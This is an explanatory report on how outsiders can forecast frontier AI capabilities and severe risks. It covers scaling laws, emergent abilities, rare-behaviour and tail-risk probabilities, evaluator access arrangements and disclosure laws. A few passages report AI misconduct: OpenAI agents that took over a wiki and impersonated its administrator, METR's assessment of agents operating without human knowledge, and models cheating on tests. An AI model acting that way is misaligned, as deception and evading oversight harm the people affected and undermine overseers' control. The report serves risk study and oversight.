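# Forecasting severe risks and emergent capabilities of frontier AI models from outside the companies

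## What an outside forecaster is trying to estimate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train these models know a good deal about them that nobody else does, including how the latest training runs went, how the strongest models score, and how often those models misbehave. They also have internal models, which they have not released but may already use for their own work. Governments, insurers and independent researchers lack most of this knowledge, but they have to judge what the next models will be able to do and how likely a rare but severe harm is.

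Outside forecasters work largely from documents. When a company releases a model, it publishes a system card reporting its tests of the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they argue how much severe risk their models pose, including internal models. An outsider's access level, meaning how much of a model and of the company's information they may use, can range from public pages alone to nearly the access an employee has. Forecasts also matter to the companies' own plans, because several have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or change course. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025.

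### How a frontier model is made

Most of a frontier model's ability begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely, and nobody writes in the facts or skills directly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the industry's other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

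Later training makes this base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that runs. They then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer it can operate. Performance also depends on how much computing the model does when it is used. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and on hard problems more steps often improve the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from later training and from computing at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

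A model's abilities can change after pretraining ends, and even after release. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of asking models to "think step by step", which made them much better at mathematical tasks without further training. Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. A test with weak elicitation understates the model's abilities, so CSET warns that tests can generally show that an ability is present but not that it is absent.

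### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. The usual measure of error is pretraining loss. To compute it, researchers give the model text it has not seen, note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A common form of the law is

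$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and *A* and *α* come from fitting the curve to models already trained. If *α* were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%.

OpenAI's record shows how little can be inferred about a model's abilities from its loss. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's evaluation data, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the third model. The formula for loss doesn't show where in that range a model becomes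 able to produce new mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes an observation by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's experience, loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a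 forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of what happened in between.

Each scaling law is fitted to a particular combination of model design and training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. A scaling law fitted to the 2019 design and data doesn't account for either improvement.

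Emergent capabilities, which cause forecasters the most trouble, are abilities that are near zero in weaker models and appear in stronger ones without anyone having predicted them from the weaker models' scores. CSET's example is three-digit addition, which language models did poorly until they reached a certain size, when their scores jumped. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition in the research literature, and researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from the way they score the tests. Under the definition used here, whether an ability is emergent depends partly on forecasters, because an ability doesn't count if someone predicted the jump from weaker models' results.

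### Three probabilities that people confuse

"How dangerous will the next model be?" can be a question about an ability, about a behaviour, or about the world.

A forecaster interested in ability might estimate the chance that OpenAI's next released model can, at least half the time, carry a month-long software project from a one-page brief to a working product. The model may not exist yet, or may exist only inside the company. Once testers can use it, finding the answer depends mostly on measurement and how hard they try.

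A rare behaviour is different, because the model is already there and the unknown is what it will do somewhere among billions of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their basic unit is the elicitation probability, the probability that one particular query makes a model produce a specified behaviour. One of their examples is a query that seeks instructions for making chlorine gas: the model may refuse almost every time and still comply on an occasional try. If the queries in use have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

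$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If every query had a one in ten million chance of causing a failure, a thousand test queries would have a 0.01% chance of producing any failures, while a billion uses would produce about a hundred. Real queries vary enormously in how likely they are to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues found that the few most likely to do so often account for much of the risk, so the average from a small test can be badly misleading.

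A forecaster may also estimate the chance of severe harm in the world, for instance that a criminal group uses a released model to shut down a region's hospitals for a week. Such harm depends on several conditions, and the model's ability or behaviour is only one of them. A forecaster might put the chance that the model has the necessary skill at 60%, the chance that a capable group tries, given the skill, at 10%, and the chance that safeguards and defences both fail, given an attempt, at 5%. Multiplying these gives 0.3%. For some conditions, the forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Where there is no useful history, forecasters often rely on an expert judgement study, a structured survey in which specialists or trained forecasters give probabilities.

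The three numbers can differ widely for the same model. A widely used model may be almost certain to explain to someone how to make chlorine gas, but people already make it by accident with household cleaners, so the added harm may be close to nothing. An ability that never appears in ordinary conversation could still matter a great deal to one well-organised group. CSET notes that predicting what benchmark results will mean in the world may be harder than predicting the results.

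### Why the median hides the tail

Tail risk is the chance of an unlikely but very harmful outcome. The standard way to weigh such an outcome against more likely ones is to calculate expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The figures below are invented.

| Outcome over a year | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 49% | $0 | $0 |
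| Small harm | 50% | $10 million | $5 million |
| Very large harm | 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The 1% outcome contributes 200 times as much to expected loss as the 50% one. The median loss, the value that the actual loss is as likely to exceed as to fall below, is $10 million here. It stays at $10 million whether the chance of the very large harm is 0.1% or 5%, provided the chance of "no harm" changes to compensate, but expected loss rises from $105 million to about $5 billion. A forecast that gives only the median therefore omits most of what a regulator or an insurer would want to know.

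Taking the median of a panel's forecasts can cause the same problem. If eight people put a catastrophe at 0.1% and two put it at 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2%. The two may be wrong, or they may know something the others don't, but the median would be 0.1% whether they said 10% or 90%.

Expected loss has problems too. It is nearly proportional to a small probability that nobody can estimate well, so if that probability is off by a factor of ten, the total is off by almost as much. It also treats losses that a society can recover from and losses that it can't as differing only in size. A more useful forecast gives the chance of exceeding each of several levels of harm. In the table's example, that would be a 51% chance of losses above $1 million and a 1% chance of losses above $1 billion. Readers could then judge for themselves how bad each would be.

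### Turning a worry into a question

These probabilities mean little unless someone could, in principle, check whether the forecaster was right. A usable question has an event, a threshold, a date and a person or body who decides the outcome. "Will AI soon be able to do long projects on its own?" has none of these, so two people could give opposite answers today and both believe three years later that they were right.

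One way to repair it uses the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, publishes such estimates. The question could become:

> By 31 December 2027, will METR have published a central time-horizon estimate of at least 500 hours for any model that the public can use? The question resolves according to METR's published figure. It is void if METR stops publishing such estimates before any model reaches the threshold.

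Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work for one person. The phrase "central estimate" specifies in advance which number to use if METR gives a wide range. The last sentence ensures that a change in METR's publishing habits doesn't count as evidence that progress was slow.

The new question has limits. It covers only the kinds of task that METR measures, and a model that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. It also leaves out internal models, which may matter most. A forecaster could include them by asking whether any company will *report* a model above the threshold, but the answer would then also depend on the company's willingness to publish. A "no" would be ambiguous too, because it could mean that no model had the ability or that nobody elicited it. It is usually better to ask two or three narrow questions about a worry, and state what each leaves out, than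 to try to cover everything with one.

### What access would settle, and what it wouldn't

Some of an outsider's uncertainty exists only because the company holds the relevant information. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), working at METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's pretraining losses, excluding its internal model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposed as the default explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and quickly applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power. If that is right, part of the recent acceleration is catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend the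 trend far into the future. If AI systems were speeding up the research instead, the pace might hold or increase. OpenAI's staff know what went into each training run, but outsiders have to reconstruct it from release dates and interviews.

Sometimes outsiders don't know about a whole line of progress. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project called RLSlow first made OpenAI's researchers confident that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. The company released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. For more than a year, an outsider extrapolating from public models didn't know about a result that a few people had already seen.

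Insiders and outsiders share other uncertainties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes the emergence of new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Pachocki has the loss figures and the unreleased models, but the forecast in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as overfeed.news summarises it, is only that "further transformative capabilities" should arrive at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, without specifying which ones. Insiders also have no special knowledge of how many criminal groups will attempt an attack or how well a hospital has defended its network.

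A forecaster can tell the two kinds apart by asking what evidence would settle the question and whether that evidence already exists. Access alone would let a forecaster read an existing training log, but it would not produce the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

A forecaster can estimate how much of their uncertainty comes from not having inside information. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company already has an internal model above some threshold. If it does, the outsider puts the probability that it will release such a model within a year at 90%; if not, at 10%. The outsider's forecast is therefore 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%. An insider knows whether the model exists, so their forecast is either 90% or 10%. The insider is still uncertain because the release could be delayed or a training run could have unexpected results. Measured by variance, knowing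 whether the model exists would remove about 60% of the outsider's uncertainty (0.134 out of 0.224), and the insider would share the rest.

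## What outsiders can see and what stays hidden

Outsiders include both researchers who read a company's website and evaluators who work in its offices, but they can answer very different questions. The table below lists levels of access from least to most. At one level, some companies let users see token probabilities, which are the chances the model gave to each candidate for the next token. Companies train released models to refuse dangerous requests, but at another level they sometimes give testers a version without that training.

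| Access | What an outsider can find out | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Which models exist publicly, which tests the company ran, the scores it chose to publish | Whether the company elicited the model well; whatever it left out |
| Ordinary use of a released model | How the model does on the outsider's own tasks; behaviours common enough to show up in a few thousand tries | Abilities behind refusals; much rarer behaviours; the next model |
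| Token probabilities or further training | Tiny chances of a particular response; abilities that a little extra training brings out | How the company trained the model; what it has in development |
| A version without refusals | Whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or only declines to use it | How well safeguards hold in the released version; who would misuse it |
| An internal model with its written reasoning | What the company's best model can do now; signs that it cheated on a test | How staff use the model; how quickly its successors are improving |
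| Rights close to an employee's | Trends in internal scores, computing power and AI use; how monitoring works in practice | Whatever the contract excludes; other companies; training runs that haven't finished |

Access to token probabilities greatly reduces the sampling needed to estimate how likely a rare response is. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million response at least once, a tester needs about 30 million tries. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate the response's probability from a single pass through the model, by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens. However, this covers only one exact wording, and a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways.

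When a released model refuses to help with a pathogen, the person asking learns little about what the model could do. A version without refusals shows what it could do, but that is more than an ordinary criminal could get from the released model. Testing the unrestricted version is therefore better for measuring ability than for estimating harm.

A model's performance also depends on its "harness", the software that turns it into an agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). If a company's staff run an internal model in a harness that no outsider has, an outsider's score for that model may be too low.

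Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of the rows. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) includes five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its February risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is much more than the public gets, but reading documents does not replace testing a model.

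### What companies withhold, and why

Companies usually withhold the computing power and data they used in training, many of their internal benchmark scores, the share of their research that AI now does, and most details of unreleased models. A forecaster who doesn't know the computing power and data can't apply a scaling law to the next model with any confidence. It is also harder to judge whether a recent acceleration will last without knowing AI's share of the research, and a forecaster who can't see the unreleased models doesn't know how capable the company's AI already is.

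Companies usually cite misuse and competition as reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, while other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply to different information. Instructions for bypassing a safeguard are dangerous for anyone to have, whereas a figure for training compute mainly helps a rival.

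What outsiders can see also changes over time. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI "led" 26% of its research and development, and in November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. Such disclosures are valuable, but the companies choose which figures to release, when to release them and how to word them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that its AI-driven speedup had "not yet" reached a factor of two, but conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that level.

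### Correcting for the release delay

A company can use a new model internally while it is still testing it, building safeguards and finding enough chips to serve customers. Anyone who forecasts from public models is therefore starting from an old position. If ability doubles every *T* months and release comes *d* months after internal use begins, a simple correction is

$$\text{internal ability} \approx \text{public ability} \times 2^{d/T}$$

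METR estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if models are released after a three-month delay, the internal model's time horizon would be about 1.8 times (2^(3/3.6)) as long as the best public model's. If the public model's time horizon were 20 hours, the forecaster would put the internal model's at about 36 hours.

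| Delay before release | Lead if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Lead if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4 times |

The delay between training a model and releasing it matters a lot, but companies seldom document it. The dates are known for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. At the late-2026 pace, a seven-month delay would put the internal model almost four times ahead of the public one. But GPT-4 was an early model from a slower period, so it is better evidence that long delays can happen than that they are normal now.

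The formula gives an average, and the real gap at any given moment may be very different. Suppose a company adopts a new internal model every four months and releases each one three months later. Its staff then have a model about 2.2 times ahead of the public one for three months out of four, and the same model as everyone else for the remaining month. Forecasters should therefore apply little or no correction when they know a company has just released its best model, and a larger one when they have seen no release for months.

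Some models are never released. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. A forecaster who estimates the typical delay before release only from released models leaves out the shelved ones, so the estimate is too short. Shelving also breaks the assumption that public models trail internal ones by a steady margin.

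Changes in release delays can distort the trend itself. If the delay grew by one month over a year, twelve months of public releases would cover only eleven months of internal progress, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 3.9. The difference is small over one year but grows as the forecast extends further ahead. It also makes progress look slower when companies are becoming more cautious about release.

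Documents about internal models go out of date too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on 5 November. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it would have doubled between those dates. The same formula applies, with *d* as the age of the evidence.

All of this applies only to the abilities that the trend measures. If one model can complete software tasks 1.8 times as long as another can, it isn't necessarily 1.8 times as persuasive or as useful to a biologist.

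### What evaluators get, and what they can publish

The widest comparison across companies comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies could operate without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about those models' capabilities, their internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues for repeating such company-wide assessments periodically, because the standard practice of assessing one model at its public release is less suited to risks from misalignment. A regular schedule would also reduce the problem of release delays for forecasters.

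The companies had no right to approve the final report, but until they approved the use of their information, they could withdraw without METR telling anyone. A fifth company could therefore have joined and withdrawn without readers knowing. Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that, to keep good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't reliably use the report to rank the four companies or to conclude that nothing embarrassing happened at them.

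Asking the right questions was also hard. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how every item in METR's questionnaire had to have an obvious connection to misalignment risk. METR could ask whether models reasoned in a form that humans can't read (all four companies said no), but a request for a detailed description of the training process would have been too open-ended. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. For months only a small group at METR could discuss the material, and new considerations came up once more people could see it. METR's own rules restrict access further. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by codename.

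Anthropic's terms of October 2026 go further, giving six METR employees company hardware, workspace and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes the arrangement. The exclusions include customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, so a leak could be damaging, and because the architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. It can make exceptions. A contract binds the six employees, and METR keeps its other staff away from their work.

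Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow investigation and must approve publication.
- In the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories set out beforehand, and the evaluator can say publicly whether those redactions were reasonable.
- In the third, which so far includes only METR, evaluators get the near-employee access and similar publication rights.

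Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a redaction category. METR can state what access it had. The other evaluators are at earlier stages. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, received the unredacted February risk report, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 follow-up questions for a pilot review, but Anthropic could veto or redact the result. Anthropic is due to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026.

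How much a reader can learn depends heavily on these terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older arrangement, relying solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later, as part of a study with much deeper access. It applied the approach to risk assessment that METR had published on 14 October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

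That disclosure right matters because the redactions were large. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly how much, but they can't redo the analysis.

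### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of that risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The act exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public doesn't get to read them.

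Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if the model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over a German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known many months before the public did. California's definition may not cover the agents' known deception, because it was aimed at a website rather than at OpenAI.

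New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can request documents and carry out its own evaluations, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also give the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of these models. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the training content.

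The United States has no comparable federal statute. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives outsiders no legal right to see anything.

A forecaster can learn from these laws which documents should exist, even without access to them. The lack of a public incident report is only weak evidence that there was no incident, because the event may not meet the legal definition or the report may have been filed with the government but not published.

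### Whether access produces evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, discusses how to make the results of outside access useful. Solaiman's remarks suggest that this depends partly on evaluators having expertise in the systems they assess and using consistent methods, because otherwise nobody can compare their results. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

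Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. In Cotra's view, the field first needs far more concrete evidence, and evaluators should publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they seldom learn about privately. Scientists with no stake in faster AI development could join the discussion, and outsiders could tell good evaluators from those that are friendly to the companies. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to rely on their judgement on hard scientific questions.

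Anthropic responds that some of the evidence can't safely go public. Its compromise is to let evaluators see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, much as bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra offers as a good example, omitted the prompts and code. Cotra also acknowledges that full openness about research would make companies lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States lose much of its lead over China.

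Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the bank comparison fails altogether because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close to Anthropic, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. However, METR runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, though it accepted free use of the models. None of this proves that METR's judgements are biased or sound, so the underlying evidence is important.

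An evaluator's announcement that a model is safe is more reassuring if the evaluator rarely clears dangerous models. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that an internal model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and an evaluator then announces that it hasn't. Suppose also that any evaluator would correctly clear a safe model 90% of the time. If a strict evaluator would wrongly clear a dangerous model 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. If a lenient evaluator would do so half the time, the chance falls only to about 19%. A reader who can't see the evidence has to guess which kind of evaluator made the announcement.

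## Why new capabilities are hard to read off scaling curves

A language model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of three-digit addition problems right. A 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and a 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Berti and colleagues cite these figures in their survey and note that overall loss declined smoothly with scale. Someone who knew only the smallest model's score and the loss curve could not have predicted the scale at which accuracy would jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of similar cases.

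At least five mechanisms can make a test score stay flat and then jump even though the model's loss falls smoothly. Several may affect the same test, and some could give forecasters more warning than others.

### The part that is smooth

The simplest scaling law relates loss to computing power alone. A widely used version from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

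$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is again the loss that no amount of scale would remove. *A* and *B* set the size of the extra loss from a finite model and finite data, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly that extra loss shrinks as *N* and *D* grow.

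Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size (*N*) against data (*D*). With the best split, the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent *αβ*/(*α* + *β*). If *α* and *β* were both 0.1, that exponent would be 0.05. The removable loss is then a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports some straight-line trends that span more than seven orders of magnitude.

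The line is less dependable than it looks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local description of the data, not a universal theorem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula above becomes less accurate as the gap in computing power between the fitted models and the model being predicted grows. The line also depends on how thoroughly the small models are tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible law when they tried four combinations of training settings for each small model, but an accurate one when they tried 256.

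Even so, loss is far easier to predict than most of what people want to know. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

### Long tasks with no partial credit

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is *p*³⁰.

| Success at each step | Success on the 30-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
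|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 4% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 21% | 14 steps |
| 0.98 | 55% | 34 steps |

The error rate at each step halves from the first row to the second, and again from the second to the third. The task length in the last column reflects this steady progress, roughly doubling each time. The score on the 30-step task stays near zero and then climbs fast, even though nothing sudden has happened inside the model.

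*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the scaling law to explain why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. If a model's loss on each token of an answer is *ℓ*, the probability of getting one token right is *e*<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, and the probability of getting *n* in a row right is about *e*<sup>−*nℓ*</sup>. Accuracy on long answers can therefore appear to jump even when *ℓ* falls smoothly.

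Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete the whole task about once in 800 attempts, so it would have an 88% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic problems for OpenAI's GPT-3 family and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the figures in the table. If one of the 30 steps is much harder than the rest, the score depends mostly on that step, and the average success rate is a poor guide to when the model will master it.

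### Wrong answers that compete with the right one

Multiple-choice tests have no long chain of steps, but their scores can also jump. A model counts as right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a model that puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct answer to a question with four options. The model is right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, as well as how much it puts on the correct one.

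The researchers tested how much this matters on five families of models and twelve benchmarks, measuring how closely results on each question tracked computing power. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the answer options summed to one. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

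Larger models usually put more probability on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest on words that aren't among the options, while a larger model gives them 10% and 15%. The larger model is five times as likely to produce the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong option a higher probability. Such shifts don't cancel out over a long test, because moving probability between two very unlikely options doesn't affect the score, while moving it to a wrong option that is nearly as likely as the correct one can change whether the model gets the question right.

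A smoother score doesn't necessarily help. The Brier score gives partial credit based on the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, but it restored almost none of the lost correlation because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options.

### Easy and hard questions that offset each other

A flat overall score can also hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined the results of 56 models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models scaled up, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell, and rose again. Below a certain amount of training compute, these changes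 roughly offset each other, so the overall score barely changed. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started improving for the second time.

One of the hard questions asks where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave that option an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the negation. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the "doesn't" will do worse on this question than one that guesses at random, so scores fall for a while as models learn.

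Results for individual questions would reveal some of this movement, but a forecaster often has only the total score. Wu and Lo also turned the pattern into a forecasting method, but they located the threshold by eye on a curve that included models beyond it. A forecaster who had only results from models below the threshold could not have located it this way.

### Skills that a model either has or lacks

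Loss is an average over many predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if each individual skill appears suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for sudden gains in Pythia, a family of small open models, using copies of the models saved throughout ten training runs at each of five sizes. The runs at a given size differed in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values.

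One task was to continue a repeated sequence. In the run examined closely, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied from run to run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models trained at each of the two largest sizes did.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction. Some of the model's attention heads went from weighting earlier tokens almost equally to picking out the few that the task required. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model hadn't improved earlier because it hadn't yet learned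 those patterns.

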